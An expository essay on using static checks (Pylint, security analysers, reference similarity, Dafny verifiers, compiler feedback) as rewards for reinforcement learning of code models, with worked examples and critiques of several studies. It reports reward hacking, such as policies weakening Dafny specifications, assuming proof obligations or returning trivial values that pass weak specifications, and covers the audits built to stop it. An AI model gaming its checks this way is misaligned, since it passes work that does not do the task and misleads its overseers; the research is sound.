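Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list, so that the answer for 5, 5, 2 is 2. The list always has at least two distinct values. One rollout is tidy but ignores the word "distinct":

```python
"""Find the second-largest distinct value in a list."""

def second_largest(values):
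    """Return the second-largest distinct value."""
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[-2]
```

Another is correct but untidy:

```python
def second_largest(L):
    S = set(L)
    S.remove(max(S))
    return max(S)
```

Pylint has nothing to report about the tidy program, which scores 10. The untidy program gets four convention messages under the default rules:

- The file has no docstring.
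- The function has no docstring.
- The argument name L is not in lower case.
- The variable name S is not in lower case.

It has four statements: the function definition, the assignment, the call to remove and the return. Its score is 10 − 10 × 4/4 = 0.

The comparison includes two more rollouts. One is the untidy program with both maximums stored in lower-case variables before use, which adds two statements and no Pylint messages. The other is the tidy program with "ordered" misspelled in the last line, for which Pylint reports an error for the undefined name and a warning for the now-unused variable. The tests use the lists [4, 9, 7], [−3, −8], [5, 5, 2] and [6, 1, 6, 3].

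| Program | Statements | Messages | Pylint score | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, wrong logic | 3 | None | 10 | 2 of 4 |
| Untidy, correct | 4 | 4 convention | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Untidy, correct, two extra variables | 6 | 4 convention | 3.33 | 4 of 4 |
| Tidy, misspelled variable | 3 | 1 error, 1 warning | 0 | 0 of 4 |

If these four programs formed a group, the mean Pylint reward would be 0.33. The tidy wrong program would get an advantage of +0.67, and the short correct program would get −0.33, the same as the program that crashes. The longer correct program would get zero. It scores higher than the short one only because the same four messages are spread over more statements.

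Switching off Pylint's convention rules removes the absurd ranking, but the wrong program then scores 10, the same as both correct ones. Only the crashing program scores 0. Pylint can detect that program's defect, but telling the wrong program from the correct ones requires knowing what the task asked for.

### Tracing untrusted input

A security analyser checks for fewer kinds of problem than a linter but traces them further through the program. After finding the established analyser CodeQL unexpectedly ineffective on one of their benchmarks, Yao and colleagues built their own for 18 classes of weakness. One is SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's input into a database query, which lets an attacker rewrite the query.

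The analyser first rewrites the program so that each variable is assigned only once, which makes it easy to trace a value back to its origin. It marks user inputs as sources and database calls as sinks. Then it searches the program's possible execution paths for one that carries a value from a source to a sink without a safeguard. A typical safeguard is a parameterised query, which sends the user's values to the database separately from the query text. The reward is 1 if the analyser finds no unsafe path and 0 otherwise.

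The static checker recognises safeguards by rules of thumb, and Yao and colleagues accepted more false alarms to catch more real problems. A safe program can therefore get 0 if its safeguard is unusual. A program that does nothing gets 1 because it has no unsafe path, which is one reason they pair this reward with tests.

### Similarity to a reference solution

An execution-free reward can also compare a program with a known solution. This measures similarity rather than detecting defects, and it requires a known solution for every training problem.

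Ouyang and colleagues measure resemblance in two ways. For the text, they count single tokens and runs of two or three tokens, giving more weight to those that are rarer across programs. For the structure, they count the types of node in the syntax tree, the pairs of types that appear as parent and child, and the tree's maximum depth. Each program thus becomes two lists of numbers. Cosine similarity compares a list with the reference's list, and gives 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The reward is

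s = 0.3 × (token similarity) + 0.7 × (tree similarity)

This reward distinguishes between programs even when all of them fail, but it can score a wrong program above a correct one. Suppose the reference solution for the second-largest task sorts the set of values and returns the second from the end. The tidy wrong program differs from it only by omitting the call that removes duplicates. Its tree similarity to the reference is 0.99, compared with 0.92 for the short correct program, counting nodes in Python's own syntax trees without docstrings. The wrong program also shares nearly all its tokens with the reference, while the correct one uses a different method.

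Similarity is more useful where the code can't run. Masud and colleagues point to code completion, where the policy writes a fragment of a larger program and there may be nothing for a test to execute. They also describe two systems that use similarity on complete programs. PPOCoder makes its execution reward less sparse by adding similarity in syntax trees and data flow. SWE-RL uses a similarity score in place of repository tests, which take a lot of compute to run.

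### What no checker can decide

Better analysers can find more defects, but none can determine the behaviour of all programs. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, meaning one that depends only on what the program computes and not on how it is written. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none do.

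The proof is short for a single case, such as sorting. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program sorts lists correctly. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then sorts its own input list with a routine known to work. The new program sorts correctly if P stops on x, but never reaches the sorting step if P runs forever. Applying the checker to the new program would settle whether P stops on x. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can settle this for every program and input, so the checker can't exist.

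A tool can determine exactly whether a program parses or has a docstring, because these are facts about its text. A tool that checks behaviour automatically must sometimes miss a defect, raise a false alarm or give no answer. The theorem still allows such a tool to be right about most short functions, so the more immediate obstacle to using static checks as rewards is that the tool has no description of the task. A perfect analysis of the tidy program would show that it returns the second-to-last value in the sorted list, but without the task description it couldn't show that this is wrong.

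### Proof checkers

A proof checker checks a program against a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the specification consists mainly of preconditions, which the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions, which must hold when the function returns. Dafny's verifier turns the program and its specification into proof obligations, logical statements that together imply that the program meets the specification, and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver often needs annotations such as loop invariants, which are facts that remain true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, a proof assistant, the author writes more of the proof and Lean checks each step.

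A verifier doesn't run the program, but if it accepts the program, the program meets its specification on every permitted input. A rejection is less conclusive because the program may be wrong or the proof may lack a step. Verifiers don't contradict Rice's theorem because they may reject correct programs.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a function that searches an array for a value x and returns an index i. The specification has three postconditions:

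1. The index i lies between 0 and the array's length.
2. If i is less than the length, the element at i equals x.
3. No element before i equals x.

A correct search satisfies all three, returning the array's length if x is absent. Without the third, the specification would be too weak, because a function that always returns the length would also pass verification, even though it never finds anything.

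Ma and colleagues trained Qwen models on this kind of signal. The policy works as an agent for up to 20 turns, in which it can call the verifier, read the failed obligations and revise. To tell failed attempts apart, they base partial credit on the share of obligations that the program meets. They sort obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions at each call, safety (such as staying within an array), loop invariants and termination. If category c has N_c obligations and the verifier reports e_c failures, its share is

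r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

and the partial credit is the weighted average of these shares. When the policy writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. The environment fixes each N_c before the episode begins, so the policy can't improve its score by adding obligations that are trivial to prove.

As with tests, partial credit can reward a program that doesn't do the task. If the three postconditions were the only obligations in the search task, the function that always returns the length would earn 0.67 without searching. A bonus of 2 for a complete proof keeps the reward for such programs far below the reward for correct ones.

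The policy could also earn the bonus by weakening the specification or by instructing the verifier to assume what it should prove. An audit checks every submission for both, and its penalties produce this ranking:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
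| Assumes an obligation instead of proving it | −2 or lower |

On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, training with the graded reward raised a 35-billion-parameter model's verified share from 66.1% to 93.5% when it had to write both code and proof. A yes/no reward with the same settings reached 71.0%. Both runs used a second model trained to write proof annotations, but the graded reward still reached 88.7% without it, so this helper doesn't explain the gap. When the code was given and the model wrote only the annotations, the two rewards reached similar shares, 76.7% and 75.2%. These figures all come from the checkpoint that scored best on the test problems, so they are probably somewhat too high.

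Ma and colleagues attribute the large gap to groups in which every attempt fails. That is plausible for the harder problems, but success isn't rare overall for a policy that starts at 66.1%. Their clearest case of rare success is writing proof annotations for programs based on real software issues, where the verified share rose from 3.1% to 68.8%. But their comparison with the yes/no reward doesn't include that task.

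The programs verified in these experiments are simplified Python models of how a repository should behave after a fix, so a proof does not check the patch itself. When the policy had to write both the model and the patch, 88.1% of the models verified after training, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the project's tests.

The audit prevents changes to a specification during training, but it can't fix one that was weak from the start. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports this problem in training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on APPS problems translated into Dafny. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for one that built without verifying, and 0 for anything else, including any change to the specification. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

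Tan then read the programs logged for five of these problems. In one, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative, and the policy's program returned 0. In another, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the program called it. Both programs passed verification without breaking any rule.

Tan responded by filtering the data. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 Dafny problems, from APPS and other sources, on how faithfully the specification matched the task, how much of the solution it gave away and how difficult the problem was. The filter kept 1,149, about half. Training on these raised the held-out reward from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247, but it fell to 0.097 by the end. The new run also had a different mix of problems and a different answer format, so the lower peak doesn't measure how much of the earlier gain was spurious. Still, the starting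 reward was much lower than before, which suggests that the weak specifications had made some successes easy and that removing them made the reward sparser. In a later setup, where the policy had up to four attempts and could read the verifier's errors between them, its verified share rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

Weak specifications are a more direct problem when the policy writes them itself. *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a policy for Dafny specifications that compiled and were consistent with the given code, and the policy learned to write specifications too weak to fail. *SpecRL* (2026) gives zero reward to trivially true specifications and to programs that add assumptions or change the original code. Without this rule, an empty specification that verifies could outscore a meaningful one whose proof fails. A rule against trivial specifications would still allow a weak postcondition such as "the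 result is not negative". *SpecRL* also uses tests to reward specifications for completeness.

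## When a static score can raise the success rate

A static reward can give different scores to programs that all fail their tests, but this is only useful if training on it makes correct programs more common. That depends on whether the policy's correct programs score higher, on average, than its failing ones.

### How a score changes the success rate

For a given task, the policy gives each program a probability and a static check gives it a score. A simple model of a training step multiplies each program's probability by exp(h × score), where h is a small step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) assumes the same form for a whole training run, because this form is the exact result of maximising a reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Updates to a real network only approximate this form.

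Let p be the policy's success rate, a the mean score of its correct programs and b the mean score of its failing ones. When h is small, exp(h × score) is close to 1 + h × score. The step therefore multiplies the total probability of the correct programs by about 1 + ha, and that of the failing ones by about 1 + hb. After rescaling, the success rate has changed by about

h × p(1 − p)(a − b)

The part after h is the covariance of score and success, with success counted as 1 or 0. Its first factor, p(1 − p), is the variance of success, which is close to p when success is rare. The second factor, a − b, is the gap between the two mean scores. The success rate rises if this gap is positive, falls if it is negative, and does not change to first order if it is zero.

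Biologists know this relation as part of the Price equation. *The Price equation program* (2018) states that the change in how common a trait is equals the covariance between fitness and the trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the relation for language models and tests it on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions whose prompts included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether its own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion too. Covariances computed from sampled answers closely tracked this change. With a static reward, training rewards the score, and correctness is the trait that may or may not increase with it.

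The table applies the formula to a policy that solves a task one time in a hundred, with ten rollouts per group. For the compiler and parser, it assumes that every correct program passes the check.

| Reward | Mean score, correct | Mean score, failing | Change in success rate per unit of h | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail tests | 1 | 0 | +0.0099 | About 10% |
| Linter | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.0010 | Nearly all |
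| Linter that favours failing programs | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.0010 | Nearly all |
| Compiler, half of programs compile | 1 | 0.49 | +0.0050 | Nearly all |
| Parser, 99% of programs parse | 1 | 0.99 | +0.0001 | About 10% |

The compiler is the most promising static check here because it rejects half the programs but no correct ones. For a yes/no check, the gap is the share of correct programs it accepts minus the share of failing programs it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same condition for noisy yes/no rewards in GRPO, where learning stops if the two shares are equal and reverses if the check accepts a larger share of failing programs than of correct ones.

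In the model, there is also a limit to how much a check can raise the success rate, because reweighting can only move probability from rejected programs to accepted ones, however long training continues. If half the programs compile, removing the rest raises the success rate from 1% to 2%. If only one in twenty compiles, the success rate can rise to 20%. A compiler reward therefore helps most when compilation is the main obstacle, and hardly helps when almost everything compiles but the logic is wrong. A real network might exceed this limit if learning to write code that compiles also improved its logic, but the reward doesn't ensure this.

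### What a denser signal is worth

In the table, the linter gives a signal in about ten times as many groups as the tests, but raises the success rate only a tenth as fast. The figure for the tests is already an average of nine empty groups, which change nothing, and one that changes a lot, so the linter's extra signal doesn't make up for its small gap.

GRPO narrows the difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. Suppose the lint scores in a group have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Dividing by it makes the linter's updates ten times as large and raises the expected gain from linting to about 0.01. Dividing the test scores by their own standard deviation raises the expected gain from tests to about 0.03. The tests still do better on average, by a factor of three instead of ten.

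Averages are less helpful when success is so rare that a run may never sample a correct program. At p = 0.00001, a run of 1,000 groups of ten has about a 10% chance of sampling at least one. If it samples none, the test reward contributes nothing. With a gap of 0.1, the linter still raises the success rate by about 1% of its current value with each step of h = 0.1. The absolute gain is tiny, but it compounds as long as the gap stays positive. At very low success rates, a static reward can therefore give small, steady gains where tests would probably give none, although the same ceiling limits them.

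Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the effect of reward spread on learning speed. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over outputs sampled from the policy for the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Assuming exact gradients and very small steps, they prove that the time needed to raise any expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

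(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long, and the actual time can be much longer. A pass/fail reward has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so its variance is close to zero when success is rare, even though the reward ranks programs perfectly.

They also prove that a model can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward and quickly from one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly. This supports rough but dense rewards less strongly than it seems to, because the inaccurate reward in the proof scores one truly good output far above everything else. A linter that scores code on docstrings and variable names can have high variance, but it doesn't single out a good output in this way.

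Their experiments used chat models and took the score from a high-quality reward model as the true reward, in place of human judgement. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on several proxies and on the true reward. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Across only a handful of rewards, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with a measure that combined the two. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the highest true reward.

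GRPO needs some difference in reward to learn from, but the size of that difference matters less because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A linter can provide the difference, but a missing docstring then produces as large an update as an undefined variable.

A dense reward may not help even if it points in the right direction. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, scored the intermediate steps of solutions to mathematics problems by sampling many continuations from each step and counting how many reached the right answer. The part of the update that this reward added to ordinary GRPO had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. Yet in training runs with equal numbers of updates, adding the reward with a small weight made no meaningful difference, and a large weight left accuracy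 12.4 percentage points lower than without it. In the large-weight runs, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% while the cosine similarity stayed above 0.96. With a different training recipe, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with the reward than without it at equal updates. Since a reward based on real outcomes can fail in this way, a positive gap for a linter is necessary but doesn't show that adding its score to the reward will raise the success rate.

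### When correct programs score lower

A negative gap is easy to produce. In the second-largest-value example, the two correct programs had Pylint rewards of 0 and 0.33, and the two failing ones had 1 and 0. The mean is 0.17 for the correct programs and 0.5 for the failing ones, so the gap is −0.33. If the policy wrote these four programs equally often, training on Pylint alone would lower the success rate by about 0.08 per unit of h.

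The average lint score would still rise. In the reweighting model, it increases at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, which is never negative. So we can't tell from a rising score whether the success rate is rising, falling or constant.

The gap can also change sign during training. Early on, a linter may mostly penalise undefined names, which break programs. Once the policy stops producing them, the remaining differences in score may come from style, or from short programs that do very little. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a class of methods with a single parameter that controls how hard the system optimises a proxy, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction once as optimisation increases. If it rises and then falls, the best place to stop is the turning point.

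Finding that point, or even the initial sign, requires correct programs. If all the sampled programs fail, their average score gives b, but a can't be calculated. With b = 0.7 and scores between 0 and 1, the gap a − b could be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.3. Sampling more failing programs would make the estimate of b more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

A few successes aren't enough to settle the question either. Suppose the scores of correct programs have a standard deviation of 0.2. Estimating their mean with a standard error of 0.05, which is barely enough to detect a gap of 0.1, takes 16 correct programs. Collecting them takes about 1,600 rollouts at p = 0.01 and 16,000 at p = 0.001, and the model could then be trained on those programs directly.

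Developers could estimate the gap from other sources, such as reference solutions or easier tasks. But a reference solution written by a person or a stronger model may be much tidier than a correct program from the policy, which would overstate the linter's usefulness. Razin and colleagues found a similar problem with chat rewards, where proxies that ranked other models' outputs well but the policy's own outputs poorly were ineffective for training the policy.

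Pooling tasks can also mislead. Suppose every program for an easy task has a lint score of 0.9 and half of them work, while every program for a hard task scores 0.6 and almost none work. Lint score and success are strongly correlated across the two tasks, but the scores within each task are identical, so a group of programs for the same task gives no signal. The useful measure is the covariance between score and success within each task, averaged over tasks. This is in line with the analysis in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), which compares the advantages that a proxy and the true reward assign to the same outputs.

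### Does code that compiles work more often?

In a compiled language, a program that doesn't compile can't pass any test, so compiling must predict correctness to some extent. It is harder to determine how often a program works once its compiler errors are gone. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, though both gave compiler feedback to models that were already trained.

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on Rust, whose strict rules on memory use make many programs fail to compile. The tasks were translating C libraries into Rust and writing small tools that use recently changed library functions. In one condition, the models got no feedback. In another, they received the compiler's error messages after finishing a program and could revise it. In the third, the system also checked the code while the model was still writing. It filled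 the unfinished parts with placeholders so that the ordinary Rust compiler could process the program. If the compiler found an error that no continuation could fix, the model started again with the error message in its prompt.

The table gives averages over the 14 combinations of model and task. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Compiler feedback | Programs that compile | Programs that pass the tests | Share of compiling programs that pass |
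|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 26.4% | 77% |
| After the program is finished | 79.3% | 59.5% | 75% |
| Also during writing | 86.9% | 63.0% | 73% |

Feedback after completion improved correctness in all 14 combinations, and adding feedback during writing gave the best result in 11 of them. The last column barely falls, which suggests that most of the programs that had failed to compile had sound logic. About two thirds of the first attempts didn't compile, and about three quarters of those that compiled were correct, so conditions were favourable for a compiler reward. But about a quarter of all first attempts were already correct, so success wasn't rare.

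Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) report less encouraging results in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*. They tested 16 models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 699 C programming tasks. Each model could revise its program up to four times after reading compiler errors from gcc. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Similarity to the reference solutions hardly changed, except for one Qwen model whose first answers had contained little matching code.

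Similarity is a poor measure of correctness when a task has many good solutions, so they also checked three tasks by hand. Across the 48 pairs of model and task, compiler access reduced the number of incorrect programs, which didn't run or made no real attempt at the task, from 26 to 14. Partly correct programs rose from 10 to 18 and correct ones only from 12 to 16, so most of the net gain was in programs that did part of the job. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea of a ceiling, since many of these models were much weaker than those in the Rust study, and fixing their compiler errors more often exposed another fault.

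Neither study shows what a compiler reward would do in training. An error message shows the model which line is wrong and often how to fix it, while a reward of 0 indicates only that something is wrong. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues suggest using the messages in training, but only as future work.

### Potential-based shaping

Since the gap is so hard to measure, it would be useful to add a static score in a way that can't change which policy is best. Researchers developed a method for this after hints had misled their reinforcement learning systems. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 example in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

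Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. It assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the difference in potential for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the cyclist gains potential on the way towards the goal and loses the same amount on the way back, so a full circle earns nothing. They proved that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged and that, without further assumptions about the problem, an added reward of any other form can make the wrong policy best.

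The reason is that the potentials cancel. Over a whole attempt, each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the sum for an attempt with N steps:

shaped total = original total + γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

All attempts at a task begin in the same state, so Φ(first state) shifts their totals equally and can't change their ranking. The final state can differ between attempts, so its potential must be zero. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10, the undiscounted totals become 1,000 and 110, and the agent learns to reach the state worth 0.

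When a program is scored only once, at the end, the attempt has a single step, from the task to the finished program. Setting the final potential to zero leaves F = −Φ(task), which is the same for every rollout in the group. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes it, so a zero-signal group still has no signal. A lint bonus paid on the finished program is equivalent to a nonzero final potential, so it changes the objective. Suppose a correct program earns 1 and the bonus is a tenth of the lint score. A policy that solves the task 1% of the time with an average lint score of 0.6 earns 0.07 on average, while a policy that never solves it but has an average lint score of 0.8 earns 0.08. A program that is both correct and tidy would still earn the most, but the policy has to produce one before training can reinforce it.

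Treating each token as a separate step doesn't change this for standard GRPO, because all the tokens in a response share one advantage. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps, so that a useful early action gets its reward immediately instead of at the end.

### Rewarding an agent for removing compiler errors

Coding agents do work in steps, and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a shaped reward for them called RLCSF. It relies on language servers, the programs that underline errors in a code editor and find where a function is defined. After each step t, the system records four quantities:

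- D_t, the number of diagnostics (the errors and warnings that the tools report)
- S_t, from 0 to 1, how far a planned edit has passed its safety checks
- A_t, from 0 to 1, how confidently the tool has identified the piece of code that the agent means
- E_t, which is 1 if the tool itself reported a failure, such as an edit that it couldn't apply, and 0 otherwise.

The potential is a weighted sum of the first three, and the reward is the change in potential minus a penalty for tool failures:

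Φ_t = −w_D D_t + w_S S_t + w_A A_t

r_t = γΦ_t − Φ_(t−1) − w_E E_t

In Zhang's example, the weights are 0.5 for diagnostics, 0.4 for safety, 0.1 for confidence and 0.5 for tool failures, with γ = 1. An agent previews renaming a function. The number of diagnostics falls from 5 to 2, the safety value rises from 0 to 1 and the confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94, so the reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924. The system counts a change in diagnostics only if both counts cover the same part of the code, so an agent can't earn a reward by checking fewer files.

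With γ = 1, adding up the rewards over N steps gives

total = w_D(D_0 − D_N) + w_S(S_N − S_0) + w_A(A_N − A_0) − w_E × (number of tool failures)

An agent can't gain reward by repeatedly creating and fixing an error, because the intermediate counts cancel. But the final count, D_N, remains in the total, so each diagnostic left at the end subtracts 0.5. Zhang notes that the failure penalty can change the best policy and describes the rest as standard potential-based shaping. But Grześ's condition requires the final potential to be zero, and the published formula doesn't set it to zero, so the formula can change the best policy even without the penalty.

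For example, a repository starts with five diagnostics unrelated to the bug the agent should fix. One agent fixes the bug and leaves the diagnostics alone, earning 1 for the task and 0 from shaping. Another clears all five diagnostics but leaves the bug, earning 0 for the task and 2.5 from shaping. Safety and confidence stay at 0 in both cases, and no tool fails. If the final potential were zero, both agents would get 2.5 from shaping, so the agent that fixed the bug would total 3.5 and the other 2.5.

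This correction would also remove the diagnostics from any comparison of whole rollouts, so standard GRPO would again learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. An algorithm that credits separate steps could still benefit, depending on the potential chosen. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the reward that the best policy would earn from there. Diagnostic counts approximate this only if code with fewer diagnostics is closer to a working solution. The covariance condition requires the same link between static score and success. Zhang reports no training run or other experiment that tests it.

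## A direct comparison of test and static rewards

The covariance formula gives the condition under which a static score should help, but only a training run can show whether it does. The DiffuCoder run described earlier, in which the test reward stayed near zero throughout, comes from *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, in which Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same tasks with different rewards. On one benchmark, DiffuCoder scored 13 percentage points higher after training on Pylint's score than after training on tests, and they conclude that static checking is the most reliable single reward on hard tasks. The evidence for this is weaker than the gap suggests, mainly because the study doesn't report the models' scores before training.

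### Two diffusion models, five rewards

DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are both diffusion language models with 7 billion parameters. On each pass through the masked text, they predict every missing token but keep only some of the predictions. The text has a fixed number of positions (256 in this study), which caps the length of the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* that too low a cap can keep a model from completing its solution.

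GRPO is also harder to apply to a diffusion model, because it needs the probability of each token under the old and new policies. A left-to-right model gives these probabilities directly, since each token depends only on the ones before it. A diffusion model can fill in the same program in many orders, so the software has to estimate them by masking parts of the finished program and checking how well the model predicts the hidden tokens. *DiffuCoder* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of complementary masks, with each token hidden in exactly one of the two, which makes the estimates less noisy but not exact.

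The training tasks come from AceCode, a public collection of Python problems with automatically generated tests. AceCode lists how often existing models solved each problem, and Ouyang and colleagues used these pass rates to divide the problems into easy, medium and hard sets. The sets therefore reflect difficulty for other models, which may differ from difficulty for DiffuCoder or Dream-Coder.

Each run made one pass through the data, with ten rollouts per problem and the same random seed. The five rewards, described earlier, were the format check, Python's parser, Pylint's score, similarity to a reference solution, and the tests. The table gives the scores in percent after training on the hard problems with each reward alone.

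| Model | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| DiffuCoder | Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| DiffuCoder | Parser | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| DiffuCoder | Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| DiffuCoder | Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |
| Dream-Coder | Tests | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Dream-Coder | Format | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Dream-Coder | Parser | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
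| Dream-Coder | Pylint | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Dream-Coder | Similarity | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

For DiffuCoder, Pylint gave the best result on all three benchmarks. It beat tests by 13.2 points on HumanEval but by less than one point on each of the other two. For Dream-Coder, the choice of reward made little difference on HumanEval and MBPP. On LiveCodeBench, tests and Pylint did worst, and the format reward did best.

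Ouyang and colleagues sampled three programs for each benchmark problem and define a problem as solved only if all three pass, but the table probably shows ordinary pass@1, averaged over the three samples. HumanEval has 164 problems, so under the strict rule every score must be a whole number of problems out of 164. One score, 53.9%, falls between 88 problems (53.7%) and 89 (54.3%), and six more of the ten HumanEval scores are impossible for the same reason. All ten do correspond to a whole number of programs out of 492, which is three for each problem.

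The strict rule measures consistency as well as ability. A model that solves every problem 80% of the time would score only about 51%, while a model that always solves 65% of the problems and never solves the rest would score 65%. If the scores are ordinary averages, the differences between rewards can't come from consistency alone, and the scores are easier to compare with other published results.

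### Easy, medium and hard problems

The best reward depended on the difficulty of the training problems. Pylint was the best single reward for training on hard problems. For medium problems, mixtures of rewards did best, reaching 66.1% on MBPP and 16.2% on LiveCodeBench. For easy problems, similarity was the best single reward on HumanEval, with 63.2%, and a mixture did best on LiveCodeBench, with 14.4%.

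Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as a reason to match the reward to the difficulty of the task. Rare success could explain why tests failed on hard problems, but not why they scored below similarity on HumanEval even with easy problems. On the easy problems, there may have been too many groups in which every program passed. The results could also be due to chance. With five single rewards, several mixtures, three benchmarks and one run of each, the winner would probably vary between the three parts even if difficulty had no effect. The differences also aren't large. The winning 63.2% on HumanEval is below the 65.2% that DiffuCoder reached with the format reward on hard problems.

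### The missing starting score

The format reward's result is also the main reason to doubt that linting produced DiffuCoder's gain on HumanEval. Of 492 programs, 265 passed after training with the test reward, 321 with the format reward and 330 with the Pylint reward. The format reward only checks whether the answer contains code, yet it led to 56 more passes than the test reward, compared with 65 more for Pylint. Linting may have contributed more on MBPP, where Pylint scored four points higher than the format reward.

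Either the format and Pylint rewards both improved DiffuCoder considerably, or training on tests made it worse while the other two rewards changed it little. The model's score before training, measured in the same way, would distinguish these explanations. Without it, the best available guide is the published pass@1 scores of related checkpoints. *Dream-Coder 7B* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports one set, and Li, Zhang and colleagues independently measured some of the same models.

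| Model | Source of the scores | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder, base model | Xie and colleagues | 67.1 | 74.2 | not given |
| DiffuCoder, after Apple's training on tests | Xie and colleagues | 73.2 | 78.6 | not given |
| DiffuCoder, after Apple's training on tests | Li, Zhang and colleagues | 69.5 | 77.6 | 9.1 |
| Dream-Coder Instruct | Xie and colleagues | 82.9 | 79.6 | 21.4 |
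| Dream-Coder Instruct | Li, Zhang and colleagues | 76.2 | 82.3 | 19.6 |

Ouyang and colleagues started from DiffuCoder's supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, which comes between the two DiffuCoder versions in the table. If that checkpoint scored around 70% on HumanEval, training on tests lowered its score by about 16 points, and Pylint merely avoided most of that drop. This is the more natural reading, but it can't be proved from the published scores. On MBPP, all five of DiffuCoder's single-reward scores on the hard problems are at least 12 points below even the base model's published score. Much of that gap may come from a different prompt or evaluation setup, which could also have lowered the starting score on HumanEval.

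Apple's results show that training on tests doesn't have to harm DiffuCoder. According to Apple's model card, *DiffuCoder-7B-cpGRPO*, one pass through 21,000 coding problems raised the model's score by 4.4% on EvalPlus, which adds tests to HumanEval and MBPP. Apple's code repository, *DiffuCoder* (2025), gives instructions for building the training set from the hard part of AceCode. Ouyang and colleagues used the same training code and the same collection of problems, but their test-trained model did much worse.

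Some of the settings differed. Gong and colleagues sampled training programs at a temperature of 1.2, while Ouyang and colleagues used 1.0. A higher temperature makes a model's choices more varied, and in Gong and colleagues' experiments, raising it from 0.2 to 1.2 made it more likely that at least one of ten programs would work. Apple's code also includes a format reward, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since adding one to the test reward in Ouyang and colleagues' study lowered the HumanEval score to 48.0%.

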